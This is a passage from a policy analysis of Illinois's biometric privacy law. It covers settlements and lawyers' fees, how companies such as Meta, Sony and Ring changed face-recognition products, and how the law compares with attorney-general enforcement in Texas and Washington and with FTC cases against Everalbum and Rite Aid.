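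Harger argues that other states should be wary of copying BIPA, because lawyers profit from cases in which nobody has to show harm. Supporters answer that the law is meant mainly to make companies obey, not to compensate people. The ACLU's lawyer said other companies "would be wise to take note" of the Clearview settlement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center noted in *Clearview AI Banned From Selling Facial Recognition Database Access to Companies* (2022) that BIPA's private right of action had made the case possible.

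If deterrence is the aim, it hardly matters whether a company's $100 million goes to users, lawyers or a charity, since the company loses the same amount. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts* reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld a settlement over location data, in a privacy case outside BIPA. Google pays $62 million to lawyers and outside organisations, and nothing to individual class members. The majority agreed that paying everyone in the class wasn't feasible.

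The deterrence argument explains why a law with damages of $1,000 needs well-paid lawyers, since hardly anyone would sue without them, but it doesn't justify every fee. A lawyer who earns 39.1% of a fund has a strong reason to ask for a bigger fund and almost none to ask for a restriction, which adds nothing to the fund. The people who most want a company to stop, such as the objector Lee, may therefore have lawyers who gain more from letting it continue.

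Judges could reduce this conflict by considering what a settlement changes before they set the fee, and by paying lawyers separately for restrictions they win. BIPA already lets a successful plaintiff recover legal costs from the company in addition to damages, so a lawyer's pay doesn't have to depend on the size of a settlement fund. Clearview paid the ACLU's legal team separately, but the $250,000 covered two years of work against a well-defended company, and that would not persuade many private firms to give up cases that might pay them millions.

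## How companies changed their products and practices

Few settlements require a company to change its product, but many companies have changed theirs anyway. Some added a consent form and kept scanning. Others did not offer a product in Illinois, stopped using face recognition, brought it back for a narrower purpose, or moved it onto the customer's device.

It is often hard to tell whether BIPA caused a change, because companies were also dealing with other laws, bad publicity and ordinary business pressures. The most useful evidence comes from companies that treated Illinois differently from other states. If a company sells a product in Indiana but not in Illinois, general distrust of face recognition can't explain the difference.

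### Adding a consent form

White Castle introduced a consent form in 2018 but kept its fingerprint scanners. BIPA almost certainly led to the form, since the company had little other reason to collect signatures from employees who log in by fingerprint.

Many other employers probably did the same, which would help explain why lawsuits later fell. Employers in general haven't lost interest in biometrics. *Stop Blaming Facial Recognition for Workplace Surveillance*, an article by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes BIPA, cites a manufacturer that reported selling five face-scanning clocks for every fingerprint model in 2020. That figure isn't specific to Illinois.

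Meta tried a consent prompt for Instagram's face effects, such as rabbit ears that follow the user's head. Axios' *Meta to disable AR filters in Texas, Illinois* (2022) reports that Meta turned off these filters in both states in May 2022. About a week later, Meta restored them in Texas with a pop-up message. The message asked users to let Instagram "use the camera to position effects on your face, eyes and hands" and told them that this was not facial recognition, according to KTRH's *Update on Instagram filter availability in Texas* (2022). Users could change their minds later in the settings.

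Meta said it had suspended the face filters to "prevent meritless and distracting litigation", according to The Texas Tribune's *A Ken Paxton lawsuit is why Texans can’t access some face filters* (2022). The Texas attorney general had sued Meta that February, so BIPA wasn't the only threat. In Illinois, people had also just begun to receive $397 each from Facebook's $650 million settlement, NBC Chicago reported.

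Meta asked for permission to use a technology that, in its view, neither state's law covered. It had reason to be careful, because software has to find a person's eyes and forehead to put rabbit ears in the right place, and that sounds like a "scan of face geometry". The Ninth Circuit didn't rule until 2024 that an identifier must be able to identify someone. Users could agree with one tap, or refuse and still use the rest of the app. That is a fairer choice than workers get at a fingerprint clock, although face filters are a much less worrying use.

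### Products that stop at the state line

Sony's aibo is a robot dog that recognises faces and grows familiar with people over time. When this version went on sale in the United States in September 2018, Sony (2018) announced that it was "not for sale or use in the State of Illinois". JD Supra's *Biometric Data Privacy* quotes a support page where Sony gives the state's biometric law as the reason. Few companies have explained such a decision so explicitly, and no other cause seems likely.

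Sony may not have needed to do this. Justin Kay, a Chicago lawyer, said at the time that complying with the law was "not particularly complicated", according to Faegre Drinker's *Want This Cute Robot Dog?* (2018). That is true for the owner, since Sony could have asked for a release during setup. But as JD Supra points out, the dog also meets other people, and getting permission from all of them would be hard. Sony could have limited the dog's memory to people who had signed a release, but that would have made the dog less sociable.

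Amazon's doorbell camera company, Ring, has a feature called Familiar Faces that recognises people who come to the door. Amazon said it would not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, according to Biometric Update's *The fight over Ring's new facial recognition feature*. In *Friendly Faces*, a thread on the forum of another camera maker, Wyze, a customer complained about a message that blocked a similar feature in those three places and Quebec.

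Ring (2025) answered written questions about Familiar Faces, its face recognition feature. The recognition runs on Ring's servers, so Ring could not easily have used Samsung's defence. When asked whether it would seek consent from anyone other than the camera's owner, Ring pointed to an in-app message reminding customers that the law may require them to get consent. Ring deletes an unnamed visitor's profile if the visitor doesn't reappear within the customer's video storage period, which is 30 to 180 days, so an unnamed postal worker who comes every morning would stay in the system indefinitely.

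Meta left Illinois out again in October 2024, when it began testing face recognition to catch scams and help people recover lost accounts. Meta vice president Monika Bickert said the company would not test the account recovery tool in Illinois or Texas, according to The Star's *Meta to use facial recognition to fight fake celebrity scams* (2024).

| Product | Announced | Places left out at first |
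|---|---|---|
| Sony's aibo | 2018 | Illinois |
| Meta's filters and avatars | Suspended in 2022 | Illinois, Texas |
| Meta's face matching against scams | 2024 | Illinois, Texas, Britain, the EU, South Korea |
| Ring's Familiar Faces | 2025 | Illinois, Texas, Portland |

Illinois is the only place excluded from all four products. Texas also had a biometric consent law in 2018, but Sony sold its robot dog there and still did in February 2024, when it excluded only Illinois and Baltimore (Sony, 2024). Meta and Ring avoided Texas after its attorney general had shown that he would enforce the law. The questions put to Ring also mentioned about 16 states that require opt-in consent for sensitive data, but Amazon announced no exclusions for those states as a group. Four products are too few to prove much, but they suggest that having a consent law isn't enough to keep a product out, and that companies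 stay away when they expect somebody to enforce it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took Ring's decision to keep Familiar Faces out of Illinois and Texas as a sign that the feature "could not survive legal scrutiny" there. That seems right, because the feature scans visitors without asking them. The camera's owner wants Familiar Faces, but it mostly scans other people. A better consent form for the owner would not have helped those people, so keeping the feature out of a state protects them more than any notice Ring could have written.

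### Facebook deletes a billion faceprints

On 2 November 2021, Facebook announced that it would shut down its system for recognising people in photos and videos. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021) said the company would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. Over a third of Facebook's daily users had the system turned on.

Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, described these people as having opted in. That may overstate how many had made a choice, because when Facebook introduced a new face recognition setting in 2019, EFF pointed out that the company had not promised in its announcement to make the setting opt-in for all existing users.

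When Facebook announced in November 2021 that it would shut down its face recognition system, Jerome Pesenti, its vice president of AI, gave "growing societal concerns" as a reason and said that regulators had yet to provide clear rules. His statement didn't mention BIPA or the $650 million settlement that a judge had approved that February. BIPA had set a fairly clear rule in Illinois in 2008, but Facebook had spent years arguing that it didn't apply. EFF later wrote that the company shut the system down only after it faced "the legal and financial consequences".

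Facebook faced other pressures too. Engadget's *Facebook is shutting down its face recognition system* noted that governments from Massachusetts to the European Union had passed or were considering partial bans. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had complained about the system for more than ten years. Forrester's *Facebook Shuts Down Face Recognition System On Its Platform* offered a commercial explanation, that the feature brought diminishing returns to a company many of its customers distrusted.

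Facebook could have complied with BIPA by turning off its face recognition system in Illinois and leaving it running elsewhere, as Meta did with the filters six months later. The worldwide deletion suggests that the company had other reasons as well. But a feature that tags friends in photos earns little directly, and after paying $650 million over one state's users, Facebook had good reason to fear similar laws elsewhere. BIPA was probably one of the main causes of the shutdown, though nobody outside the company can say whether it would have happened without the law.

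The decision also overrode the wishes of people who liked the feature. Facebook's automatic photo descriptions for blind people had named someone in about 4% of pictures. Afterwards, the descriptions could still include the number of people in a photo, but could no longer name them.

### Meta brings face recognition back

In his statement, Pesenti had left open the possibility of using face recognition again, calling it valuable for unlocking accounts and preventing fraud. Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024) described systems for both purposes. One checks suspicious advertisements for the faces of celebrities whose pictures scammers often use. The other compares a video selfie with the photos on a locked account to check whether the person seeking access is its owner.

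Meta's uses of facial recognition for account recovery and for protecting public figures from scams are both narrower than its old tagging system, which looked for users in everybody's pictures. But Meta keeps public figures' faceprints for longer. For account recovery, Meta says in *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* that it asks for separate consent each time and deletes the faceprints after the comparison, though it may regenerate them to check that the technology works. For public figures, according to *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams*, it keeps a faceprint for 12 months and then makes a new one from the same photo, for as long as the person stays in the programme.

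The law in each place also affected how Meta sought consent. In the first countries, it enrolled public figures automatically and let them opt out. When it extended the system to Britain and the EU in March 2025, it invited them to opt in. Meta said this expansion followed "engagement with regulators". In Illinois, BIPA has no regulator to consult, so a company has to rely on its lawyers and may learn years later from a judge that they were wrong. That uncertainty may deter companies from offering some products there that a judge would have allowed.

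Meta's help page *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* now also lists detecting content about violent events and child sexual exploitation among the technology's uses. The page doesn't say whether Illinois and Texas are still excluded. It says that other people's faces may pass through the system "incidentally and temporarily", and that Meta deletes their faceprints after the comparison without identifying them. Meta doesn't ask for these people's consent, but the risk to them is much lower than when Facebook kept a template for later use.

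In 2021, Meta dropped a plan to put face recognition in its first Ray-Ban glasses because of technical difficulties and ethical questions, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses*. By February 2026, the company was working on a feature called Name Tag, which would tell wearers who was in front of them. An internal memo proposed launching it "during a dynamic political environment", when civil society groups would be busy with other concerns. EPIC (2026) wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and state officials asking them to stop the feature.

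In June a security researcher found that much of the system was already on customers' phones (Buchodi, 2026, *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*). When Buchodi fed a test photo to Meta's app, the software found the face, turned it into 2,048 numbers, searched an index on the phone for a similar set, and displayed "Person Recognized". Buchodi had to start the process by hand and found no sign that it was running for ordinary users.

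After *WIRED* reported on facial recognition code in Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses app, Meta removed it in an update on 5 June. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that "no final decision" had been made, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026). *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) describes a Meta patent, published in August, on using face recognition to identify people and assemble video highlights of an evening. A patent doesn't commit a company to selling anything, and Meta doesn't seem to have launched the feature since.

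The company removed the code within about two days of the news, whereas the BIPA case over photo tagging took five years to settle. Publicity was clearly the immediate cause this time, and the possibility of lawsuits can only have added to the pressure. But a company can restore deleted code once public attention moves on, while a large damages claim persists.

### Keeping the data on the device

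Meta's glasses app matched faces on the customer's phone, as Samsung's gallery does. Mayer Brown writes that businesses have for years explored such designs to reduce their risk under BIPA. Pesenti also praised on-device recognition in 2021 because it does not require sending face data to an outside server.

BIPA is unlikely to be the only reason for the trend toward keeping biometric data on the device. Apple already kept fingerprints on the phone when it introduced its fingerprint reader in 2013, well before the wave of lawsuits. Processing on the device is often faster, works without a connection, saves the company the cost of servers and is a good selling point. The Samsung decision gives companies another reason to choose this design, but it can't explain products released before it.

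Whether the design is a way round the law or the protection that legislators wanted depends on which danger one has in mind.

| Danger | Effect of keeping the data on the device |
|---|---|
| The company sells or shares faceprints | Prevents it, if the company can't retrieve them |
| A thief steals millions of faceprints at once | Largely prevents it, though a thief can still attack one phone |
| Faceprints are kept indefinitely | None, unless the user can delete them |
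| People are scanned without knowing it | None |
| A stranger uses a faceprint to identify someone | None |

When a scan is used to unlock a phone, storing it on the device is very close to what the legislators wanted. The owner sets up the scan, knows what it is for and can delete it, so also requiring a written release would add little.

When a photo app scans every face automatically but keeps the data on the device, the data are much safer than on a server, but the customer may never learn that they exist. Mayer Brown advises companies to let users turn the feature off and delete the data, and to consider giving notice and asking for consent even when the data stay on the device. This is good advice, but companies have less legal reason to follow it after the Samsung decision.

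In glasses that recognise strangers, comparing faces on the phone would mostly be a way round the law, because being identified harms the person in front of the wearer whether the comparison happens on a phone or in a data centre. If wearers supplied the names, Meta could argue that it had only provided a tool, like the maker of a camera lucida. That argument would be much weaker if Meta sent faceprints of Instagram users to the phone, because Meta would have had to control the faceprints first. Buchodi saw no such transfer in the test.

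Legislators could address the secrecy and keep the benefits by requiring whoever designs a face recognition feature to show a notice and provide an off switch, wherever the data are stored. That would help the device's owner, but only limits on what the product may do would effectively protect strangers whose faces it scans.

### What critics say the law costs

In a statement on the 2024 amendment, ITIF said BIPA had led companies to limit the technology they offer in Illinois "or even pull out of the state entirely". The first part is true. Sony withheld a robot dog from Illinois, and Ring also limited what it offers there. But ITIF named no company that had left the state.

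Kouri Marshall of the Chamber of Progress, the technology industry group that published Harger's study, said companies see Illinois as "a legal minefield" and hold back useful technology. Biometric Update's *Illinois business community fighting for further reform of biometrics regulation* noted that Marshall gave no examples. Several exist, but it is harder to tell how much people in Illinois lost as a result.

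Meta's tools against scams are probably the critics' best example. The company reports that face recognition more than doubled the number of fake celebrity advertisements it could detect and remove in testing. It also says that user reports of such advertisements fell by 22% worldwide in the first half of 2025, after several measures that included face recognition. Both figures come from Meta, which wants to use the technology more widely. People in Illinois may have shared some of the benefit, because removing an advertisement for everybody protects them too.

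People locked out of their accounts lose less, because those who don't use face recognition can still go through manual review or confirm their identity another way. Meta says verifying by selfie usually takes about a minute and is harder for hackers to abuse than documents, so going without it mostly means delay and somewhat weaker security.

Blind people lost the names in photo descriptions, which was more serious because no notice or setting could restore them. This loss is harder to attribute to BIPA, an Illinois law, because Facebook removed the names worldwide. A narrower system might have kept naming friends who had expressly agreed to it, which the law allows.

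Employers complain more about cost than about losing technology. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) argued that BIPA is too complex for firms without large compliance departments. Citing the Illinois Chamber, it also said that most defendants are small businesses, but it gave no breakdown by size. The duties are not very complicated for a firm with one fingerprint clock, but the penalty for overlooking them can be heavy. A restaurant with 20 workers would face $20,000 for a careless violation and $100,000 for a reckless one, plus legal fees.

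The 2024 amendment may have helped such firms less than expected. John Ochoa, a lawyer quoted by Biometric Update, said that most cases had already been settling per person and that the demands he saw had hardly changed.

The U.S. Chamber also objects that BIPA has no "cure period", in which a company could correct a mistake before anyone could sue. A cure period would spare a restaurant that had never heard of the law, but a company that knew about the law could wait for a complaint before complying, at no extra cost. Limiting the cure period to very small firms' first violations would avoid most of that problem.

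ITIF's more recent article makes a better argument, that the law should regulate what employers do with data rather than whether they collect it. It cites a 2023 Pew survey in which tracking attendance was the only workplace use of face recognition with more supporters than opponents, while 70% opposed analysing workers' facial expressions. A face-scanning clock also works for someone with gloves or dirty hands, but BIPA doesn't forbid such clocks. ITIF's list of safeguards includes adequate security and limits on purpose, retention and secondary use, and BIPA already requires much of this regardless of consent.

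Supporters of the law mostly answer that companies wouldn't behave well without the threat of lawsuits. EFF drew this conclusion from Meta's glasses, and the ACLU had told other companies to take note of its settlement with Clearview. Michael Karanicolas, a legal scholar, calls informed consent "clearly ineffective" in WBHM's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void*, but says the Illinois law has "real teeth" because people can sue. When Facebook shut down its system, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, called for clear rules and an active regulator in addition to lawsuits.

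These groups also have an interest in the argument, since several campaign for such laws or bring cases under them. Their evidence about companies' motives is no better than the critics' evidence about costs. Both sides rely on a few famous products, and neither can see how companies decided internally what to build.

### Jobs and investment

The evidence for claims about the wider economy is even weaker. Illinois Policy's *Illinois biometric data law a threat to businesses* calls for reform or repeal and cites $21 billion in tort payouts in Illinois in 2022. That figure covers all injury claims, including those for car crashes and medical errors, so it provides almost no evidence about biometrics. Facebook's entire $650 million settlement would be about 3% of it.

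Business groups also told legislators that BIPA discourages AI investment in the state. This argument is weak for consumer products because the law protects people in Illinois, so a start-up that scans their faces runs much the same risk whether its office is in Chicago or Austin. To avoid that risk, it would have to give up its Illinois customers. The argument is stronger for research on faces collected from the web, which a company has a reason to do in another state, as Microsoft and Amazon did.

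The critics' statements cite no comparison of Illinois with similar states, although one would be much more informative than another list of settlements. Researchers could measure how something changed in Illinois after a legal shock and subtract the change elsewhere:

effect = (Illinois after − Illinois before) − (other states after − other states before)

The outcome could be jobs at AI companies, patents, the share of employers with biometric clocks, or the share of firms with a published retention policy. As an invented example, suppose the share of employers with such clocks rose from 10% to 14% in Illinois and from 10% to 20% in neighbouring states. The estimated effect would be 4 − 10 = −6 percentage points. A real test could use two changes in Illinois law. Rosenbach made lawsuits much easier in 2019, and the amendment made them less valuable in 2024. If the law deters investment,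 the effect should grow after 2019 and shrink after 2024.

Even a careful study comparing Illinois with other states would miss some of BIPA's influence, because it can detect only differences in how companies treat the states. Facebook deleted its faceprints everywhere at once, so comparing Illinois with Indiana would show no effect from that decision, even if BIPA had been the only reason for it.

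## How enforcement by public officials compares

Texas and Washington also regulate companies that collect people's biometric data, but only the attorney general can enforce their laws. The laws differ from BIPA in other ways, so the comparison is rough. It still gives a fair idea of what happens to a consent rule when the people it protects can't sue.

### Twenty years without a case in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to collection and use of biometric identifiers* took effect in September 2001, seven years before BIPA. Many accounts date the law to 2009, when the present version took effect. A company must inform a person and get their consent before capturing their fingerprint, voiceprint, eye scan or record of face geometry for a commercial purpose, but the consent need not be in writing. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty, which is up to $25,000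 per violation.

Opponents of the Texas bill warned that a company could still demand a fingerprint as a condition of doing business, according to the House Research Organization's bill analysis, *Regulating the collection and use of biometric identifiers* (2001). They wanted the bill to require companies to give people who refused the same service as everyone else. Texas legislators didn't add that protection, and Illinois later left it out too.

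No Texas attorney general used the state's law until February 2022, when Ken Paxton sued Meta over Facebook's photo tagging. Companies had not always obeyed it before then. Facebook introduced the feature in 2011 and, according to the Texas Attorney General's Office, turned it on for all Texans without explaining how it worked. Illinois users sued over it in 2015. Texas waited seven more years, until Facebook had shut the system down and the Illinois case had settled for $650 million, which showed Texas what such a claim was worth. A month after Paxton sued, the law firm Winston & Strawn (2022) warned companies that large BIPA settlements could lead officials to revive other dormant laws.

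### What Meta and Google agreed to

*Texas Obtains $1.4B Settlement From Meta over Facial Recognition Data* (Torralva, 2024) reports that Meta reached a deal in May 2024, just over a week before the trial was due to start. Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion without admitting wrongdoing, with $500 million due first and then $225 million a year from 2025 to 2028. It must also tell the attorney general about current or planned activities that may fall under the biometric law, and if Texas objects, the two sides have 60 days to try to settle the matter (The Texas Tribune, 2024).

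That gives Meta an official to consult before it launches a product. But Texas had also asked for an order to destroy models trained on Texans' biometric data, and EFF points out that the settlement doesn't require this. Paxton's office said the deal would "stop the company's practice" of capturing biometric data without authorisation, although Facebook had shut down its tagging system more than two years earlier.

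Paxton sued Google in October 2022 over Google Photos, which groups pictures by face, and its Nest home devices, which match faces and voices. The complaint, quoted in The Record's *A long-dormant Texas privacy law is finally being put to use*, accused Google of recording "friends, children, grandparents, and guests who stop by". Google replied that users could turn off the photo grouping and that the Nest features were off by default. This reply addresses the complaint only as it applies to the device's owner, not to guests.

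Google agreed in May 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle two lawsuits, one over biometrics and one over location tracking and searches in Google's private browsing mode, so only part of the sum concerns biometrics. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025) reports that Google must update its privacy disclosures, which the company says it had already done or announced. A Google spokesman told ProPublica that the settlement would place no new restrictions on the company's practices.

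### Who received the money

Both companies pay the state. When the settlements were announced, Paxton's office didn't say how it would use the money, and there seems to be no public plan to pay individual Texans. In Illinois, Facebook users who filed a claim received about $400 each.

Meta paid almost the same amount per resident in the two cases. Its $1.4 billion settlement in Texas comes to $48 for each of the state's 29 million or so residents, and its $650 million settlement in Illinois comes to $50 for each of about 13 million. Texas law allows a far higher penalty per violation, so the similarity suggests that neither settlement was based closely on the amounts in the statute.

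Private lawyers also earned large fees in Texas, because Paxton hired outside firms for both cases. Texas paid two firms $143 million in the Meta case, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. A third firm billed $156.5 million for the Google cases, including $77.3 million for the biometric one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Norton Rose Fulbright Bills Texas $156 Million in Google Win* (2026). Together, the fees for Meta and Google were about 11% of the two settlements. The lawyers in the Illinois Facebook case received $97.5 million, or 15% of the settlement, according to ILR's *A Bad Match* (2021), a paper from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's campaign against excessive litigation.

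The Texas contracts generally paid a firm either a percentage of the settlement or four times its normal hourly bill, whichever was less. Keller Postman could have claimed up to $154 million of the Meta settlement under the percentage method, but billed $97 million under the hourly one. One of its lead lawyers, Zina Bash, had worked for Paxton. Six and a half hours of her work in one day cost the state $24,570, compared with $641 if she had still been on its staff.

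These contracts give public enforcement a problem familiar from class actions. Darren McCarty, a former senior lawyer in Paxton's office, told ProPublica that private lawyers have a reason to put money ahead of restrictions. McCarty had reported Paxton to the FBI and is not a neutral witness, but the Google settlement fits his description. When 40 other states settled with Google over location tracking in 2022, they got only $392 million between them, but they also restricted how Google could share location data with advertisers and required annual compliance reports.

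Texas hires firms this way unusually often. California and New York have signed no such contracts since 2015. But the practice is spreading, and Bloomberg Law's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* quotes Marc Zwillinger, a privacy lawyer, as saying that lawsuits by attorneys general and by private plaintiffs are "becoming the same".

### Washington and the three records compared

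Washington's 2017 law requires less of companies. Before enrolling someone's biometric identifier in a database for a commercial purpose, a company must either give notice, obtain consent or provide a way to prevent later commercial use, according to the text published by the Washington State Legislature. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Washington Becomes Third State to Enact Biometric Privacy Law* explains that the law also has a broad exception for security purposes.

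The Record's *Why an Illinois law is at the center of Congress’ debate* reported in 2023 that Texas and Washington had brought two biometric cases in total. Both were Texas suits, one against Meta and one against Google. No case under Washington's 2017 law seems to have become public since then.

| | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law in force since | 2008 | 2001 | 2017 |
| Who can sue | People affected | Attorney general | Attorney general |
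| Years before the first known case | Over 6 | Over 20 | 9 so far |
| Known cases | More than 2,000 | 2 | None |
| Largest settlements | $650 million (Facebook) | $1.4 billion (Meta), $1.375 billion (Google, including other claims) | None |
| Defendants | Mostly employers, also suppliers and consumer apps | Large technology companies | None |

Illinois also had a quiet period. A right to sue has little effect until lawyers notice it and think they can win, and ILR counts only 15 BIPA class actions through the end of 2016, all filed in 2015 or 2016.

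The choice of defendants differs even more than the number of cases. Paxton's two cases brought in far more money than the eight Illinois consumer settlements that Harger studied, and both concerned technology that recognises faces or voices on a huge scale. Someone mainly worried about that kind of AI might prefer Paxton's choice of targets to thousands of lawsuits over time clocks. But Texas has no known case against an employer. A warehouse worker in Houston whose boss skips the consent step has a legal right but no way to enforce it.

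### Everalbum and the deletion of trained models

The Federal Trade Commission has no biometric law to enforce. It relies on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes substantial injury, or is likely to.
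- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

The FTC's 2021 case against Everalbum was about deception. In 2017, the company's photo storage app, Ever, began grouping pictures by the faces in them. Everalbum told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on. For most users, it was on by default until April 2019, and they couldn't turn it off. Everalbum also took millions of face images from users' photos to help develop face recognition that it sold to businesses. It said it would delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but it kept them.

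The FTC did not fine Everalbum but ordered it to delete former users' photos, the faceprints of users who hadn't expressly agreed to face recognition, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. The last requirement matters most for AI, because a company that deletes only the photos keeps the models it trained on them. A company that pays damages usually keeps the data as well as the models.

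BIPA also allows judges to order changes, so private plaintiffs can obtain deletion, as agencies can. But whoever brings the case has to insist on it. Texas asked Meta for deletion but settled for money, and the ACLU got a deletion clause from Clearview that allowed the company to rebuild its faceprints.

Everalbum's conduct also suggests that an unenforced law may be enough to get people a consent screen. From May 2018 the company let users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union choose whether to turn face recognition on, almost a year before it gave other users the same choice. Neither Texas nor Washington had ever enforced its law, but Everalbum needed a consent screen for Illinois and Europe anyway, and showing it in two more states took almost no extra work. The Texas law did not, however, stop Sony from selling its robot dog there.

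### Why consent would not have helped Rite Aid's customers

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The FTC alleged in a December 2023 complaint that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. They searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in shops in mostly Black or Asian neighbourhoods than in mostly white ones.

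Errors of this kind are hard to avoid when a system compares every visitor with a long list. Suppose a shop has 1,000 visitors a day and a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. The software makes 10 million comparisons a day and produces about 10 false alerts. If it also correctly identifies one person on the list each day, about 10 of the 11 alerts are wrong. According to the FTC, Rite Aid made the problem worse by using low-quality pictures and failing to test the system's accuracy before installing it.

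The FTC treated this as an unfair practice. Being searched or publicly accused is a substantial injury, and shoppers could hardly avoid it because Rite Aid didn't tell them about the system and discouraged staff from mentioning it. A notice at the door would have weakened the argument that shoppers couldn't avoid the harm, but neither notice nor consent would have prevented false matches or made the software more accurate for Black customers. A customer could read a perfect notice, sign a release and still be searched because she resembled a blurry picture of somebody else.

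Under its agreement with the FTC, Rite Aid could not use face recognition for security in its shops for five years and had to delete the pictures it had collected, along with any algorithms built from them. To use such a system afterwards, it would have to test for errors, notify the people it enrolled, and stop if it couldn't control the risks. The FTC thus kept notice as one safeguard among several. The chain closed its last shops in 2025, before these conditions could be tried.

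Neither of the state laws enforced by attorneys general would do much about a system like this. Washington's law exempts security uses. Since January 2026, Texas's *Business and Commerce Code* has exempted AI that a company uses to detect or prevent illegal activity, which would probably cover shoplifting. The Texas amendments also exempt AI training, unless somebody uses the system to identify a specific individual. But they added a useful rule for people whose pictures companies copy from the web, which is that a photo's presence online doesn't count as the pictured person's consent if someone else posted it.

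The FTC's approach also has limits. Everalbum and Rite Aid both settled, so no judge ruled on whether the agency could have imposed these terms on a company that fought the case. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and its priorities change with its leadership.

### The case for letting people sue

Officials have too few lawyers. Hayley Tsukayama of EFF told The Record that most attorneys general have no separate privacy department, and that the rest have only a couple of lawyers in theirs. The legal scholar Lauren Henry Scholz argues in *Private Rights of Action in Privacy Law* (2022) that private suits add resources and information that public enforcers lack. She also thinks it matters that people can assert their own rights. Her argument about resources and information is strong, given that Texas went twenty years without bringing a case. Her argument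 about people asserting their own rights is weaker for class actions, because most class members take no part in them.

In *Privacy Harms* (2022), Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove respond to the complaint that plaintiffs often can't show any harm. Many privacy violations do a little damage to many people, or create a risk of harm that may not appear for years, and judges tend to dismiss both. Citron and Solove argue that whether plaintiffs must prove harm should depend on the purpose of the lawsuit. Requiring proof makes sense when the purpose is to compensate people, but much less sense when it is to deter companies. That justifies fixed damages without proof of loss, but leaves open who should collect the money, since a fine from an attorney general also deters companies.

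A better reason to involve private plaintiffs is that their lawsuits don't depend on an official's political interests. In October 2026 Paxton sued OpenAI under other laws while he was running for the US Senate. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) notes that Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT, was funding his campaign. Texas had taken no action over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, while California's attorney general had opened an investigation. This doesn't prove that Paxton was doing Musk a favour, and he has sued many other technology companies. But if he decides not to act against Grok, no Texan can use the state's biometric law against it, whereas people in Illinois can sue without an official's approval, as Cesar Padilla did over his selfies.

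### The case for leaving it to officials

ILR argues that only attorneys general should enforce privacy laws, because they are experts who can use discretion and won't sue over a trivial mistake by a firm that is trying to comply. It says private suits lead to inconsistent rulings and push companies to settle claims in which nobody was hurt. An official can also bargain for changes to a product. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay Texas over $1 billion in a case about children's safety and to apply stricter age checks.

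The conflicting rulings on Samsung, Apple and the 2024 amendment give some support to the complaint about inconsistency. Texas has avoided such conflicts mainly because its courts have issued hardly any rulings. Both of its big cases settled, so companies still have no Texas ruling on what "capture" means for an app that keeps faceprints on a phone.

Suits by public officials also put pressure on companies to settle. Texas's penalty is $25,000 a violation, so a company that scanned a million Texans without consent could face $25 billion. Careless violations involving as many people in Illinois could bring $1 billion. Google paid to settle with Texas even though it was winning on appeal. One Texas court had just ruled that the state couldn't sue Google there over location tracking, and another had allowed Google to question the state about its allegations in both cases.

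During a debate over a federal bill, the think tank ITIF went further, arguing that private lawsuits are likely to be meritless if people can sue only after the FTC and every attorney general have declined to. The Facebook case is a good counterexample, since private plaintiffs sued over photo tagging seven years before Texas sued over the same feature and obtained a $1.4 billion settlement. The Record notes that ITIF receives money from Facebook, Google and Clearview.

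On balance, the evidence favours having both private suits and public enforcement. Private suits reach ordinary employers that no attorney general will pursue, while officials are better placed to demand that a company delete a model or stop using it. But including a private right to sue may make a privacy law harder to pass. Marcus, in *Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act and the Private Right of Action*, recalls that Florida's 2021 privacy bill failed because legislators couldn't agree on one.

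### Compromises between the two

Cure periods are the compromise business groups ask for most often. A failed 2021 Illinois bill would have given companies 30 days to fix a violation before anyone could sue. A cure is harder to define for AI, because a new consent form covers future scans but doesn't remove earlier ones from a model the company has already trained. An effective cure period would have to require deletion, as the FTC did with Everalbum.

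Legislators could also let people sue only for an injunction, without damages, which is much like what the ACLU sought from Clearview. But few lawyers would bring such cases unless the losing company had to pay their full fees. As with a cure period, an employer could skip the consent form until somebody sued, and would then owe only legal costs.

A third design lets people sue for damages but requires them to prove a loss. Washington's My Health My Data Act, a 2023 law that also covers biometric data, allows private suits through the state's consumer protection act, which requires an injury to the plaintiff's business or property. A missing notice rarely causes such an injury, so most BIPA cases would probably fail under this requirement.

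Caps on damages weaken the law less. The 2024 limit in Illinois helped small employers most, and a second cap tied to revenue, like the one on fines in European privacy law, could protect popular apps from ruinous damages while still holding them liable. By contrast, a 2023 bill in the Texas Legislature would have expanded enforcement by letting affected individuals sue for the state's penalty of up to $25,000. The current statute does not give them that right.

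### The right to sue in Congress

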